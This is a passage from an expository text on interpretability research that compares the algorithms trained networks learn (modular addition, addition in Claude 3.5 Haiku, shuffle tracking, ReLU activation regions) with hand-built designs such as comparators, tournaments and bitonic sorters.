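A finite number of units only approximates the integral. With eight evenly spaced preferred angles, the sum for the correct answer ranges from about 0.60 to 0.79, depending on θ, instead of always being 0.667. With sixteen, it ranges from about 0.65 to 0.69. The trained network's preferred angles are only roughly evenly spaced, and its sums differ from the integral by 3% to 5%. The network still answers correctly on every allowed input, because only the highest score counts.

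The averaging step works poorly when a and b are almost opposite each other on a circle, because their average is then close to the centre and gives little information about the direction. For two numbers that differ by 27, such as 3 and 30, the average on the first circle is only 0.027 of the radius from the centre. On the circle with steps of 22/59 of a turn, it is 0.98 of the radius from the centre, so the possible answers can still be separated there.

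The trained network has a second remedy that the pizza algorithm does not include. Most units also respond weakly to a second circle, on which every step is twice as large. Together, these weak responses raise the score of the correct answer most when a and b are opposite each other on the first circle. This largely corrects the weakness, so a simpler formula that ignores distance from the centre explains 98% of the variation in the scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula alone.

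Yip and colleagues also used the integral to prove upper bounds on the error without running the network on every pair. For the four circles, the bounds are between 48% and 70%. These are far above the true errors of 3% to 5%, but they are still informative because they are below 100%.

The account fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, each unit wrote to the same circle it read from. Yip and colleagues tested the integral on each circle in these 100 networks, and all the measured errors were below 10% for 295 of the 358 circles.

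### A rough total and a last digit

A large language model also uses an approximate calculation to produce an exact sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates that the answer is around 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

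A hand-built adder carries digits from column to column, which requires very precise weights in some of the hand-set transformers described earlier. The language model uses a rough total to determine the tens digit, so that total only has to be accurate to within about five.

### Combining shuffles in a tree

Some transformers that learn to track shuffled objects are recursive and parallel in the same way as Huybrechs's networks. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to give the current order. Most experiments began with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text.

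An ordinary program would apply the shuffles one after another. A transformer that applied one per layer would need about 100 layers, but transformers can also combine shuffles before applying them. Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and four shuffles swap the first two objects, the last two, the first two again and the last two again. Applied one at a time, they give BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. But the first two shuffles together move the front object to the back, and so do the last two shuffles. Doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB.

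The first layer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, the second can combine those results in pairs, and so on, in the same way that a tournament finds a maximum. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, because 2⁷ = 128.

To test for this tree, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle of a sequence, which changed the final answer, and then restored the original activations at one layer for the first few positions. In a tree, information about the first shuffle moves twice as far along the sequence with each layer, so the number of positions they had to restore to bring back the original answer should grow exponentially with depth, and it did. They also trained linear readouts to recover the current order from each layer. The share of positions at which this worked rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, which also fits a tree.

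Some models used the tree for everything, while others first worked out parity, meaning whether the shuffles so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps. Parity rules out half the possible orders, leaving three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. Attention heads in the early layers of these models focused on shuffles made up of an odd number of swaps. The models then used a tree to work out the rest of the answer.

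Transformers struggled to learn parity in the experiments described earlier. Here they received the correct answer after every shuffle, including the first few, which may have made parity easier to learn.

Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method. Pythia models tended to use the tree alone if they had been trained on text first, and parity plus a tree if they had not. Training a model on parity beforehand made it more likely to use parity plus a tree. Models that used only the tree were generally more accurate on sequences longer than those in training, but both kinds became much less accurate not far beyond the training lengths.

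Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the shuffles one by one or computed the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. They caution that a model could pass all their tests without following the tree exactly, and expect the real mechanisms to be more complicated.

### Fewer regions than folding allows

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) investigated whether trained networks have exponentially many linear regions, as folding networks do. They counted *activation regions*, within which every unit stays on or stays off. A network never has more linear regions than activation regions.

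In experiments with networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, a network with N hidden units had about N²/2 regions on a plane through the input space before training, whatever its depth. For three layers of 20 units, this is about 1,800. During training, the number fell slightly and then recovered, but it never grew exponentially.

Someone setting the weights by hand could create far more linear regions with the same three layers of 20 units. In each layer, ten units can fold one coordinate of a square into ten pieces, and the other ten can fold the second coordinate. Three layers then divide each coordinate into 1,000 pieces, which gives a million regions.

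Recognising digits may not require many regions. But Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorise random data, where more regions would help, and the number still stayed close to its starting value. They explain that a unit has to switch on and off many times across the input to create many regions. This requires either very steep slopes or slopes carefully matched to the biases, and neither is likely to come from random starting weights or gradient descent.

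They also proved that the average number of regions has a limit that doesn't depend on depth, as long as the slopes and the distribution of the biases stay within certain bounds. Training isn't guaranteed to keep the slopes and biases within those bounds, so the claim about trained networks relies on their experiments.

This evidence counts against folding but not against sorting networks. Sorting sixteen numbers requires one linear region for each ordering, or about 21 trillion. The formula that gives N²/2 for a plane gives N¹⁶/16! for sixteen inputs, which is about 6 × 10²⁶ for the 320 units of the bitonic sorter. An ordinary network of that size could therefore have far more regions than sorting requires.

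### Matches and mismatches with hand designs

The table compares each trained network with the closest hand-built design.

| Trained network's task | Hand-built design | Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two numbers | Comparator | Match | The same two comparing units, with unequal weights |
| Second-largest of ten | Chain of comparators | Partial match | The parts of a comparator are present, but most units are unexplained |
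| Shuffled objects | Tournament | Partial match | Results combine in a tree, sometimes after a parity step |
| Sorting ten numbers | Bitonic sort | Mismatch | Attention picks the next number directly |
| Largest of four | Tournament | Mismatch | Attention weighs all the numbers at once |
| Addition modulo 59 | Three-unit formula | Mismatch | Hundreds of units approximate an integral |
| Addition in a language model | Adding digits with carries | Mismatch | A rough total is combined with a last digit |
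| Recognising digits | Repeated folding | Mismatch | The number of regions barely changes in training |

Architecture and input format explain some of these results. The two networks with parts of a comparator have ReLU units and receive numbers as quantities, so they can subtract one from another directly. The transformers receive each number as a separate symbol, and attention lets them directly select one entry from many. We therefore cannot infer from a mismatch in a transformer what a feedforward ReLU network would learn if trained to sort.

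Selection effects probably also make matches with hand designs look more common than they are. Researchers mostly manage to decode small models trained on tidy tasks, and they usually pick tasks with a short, known solution. They are also more likely to recognise a comparator or a tree than a mechanism nobody has described before. Even small networks are hard to understand fully. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, and a version that ARC improved by hand reaches 99.99%.
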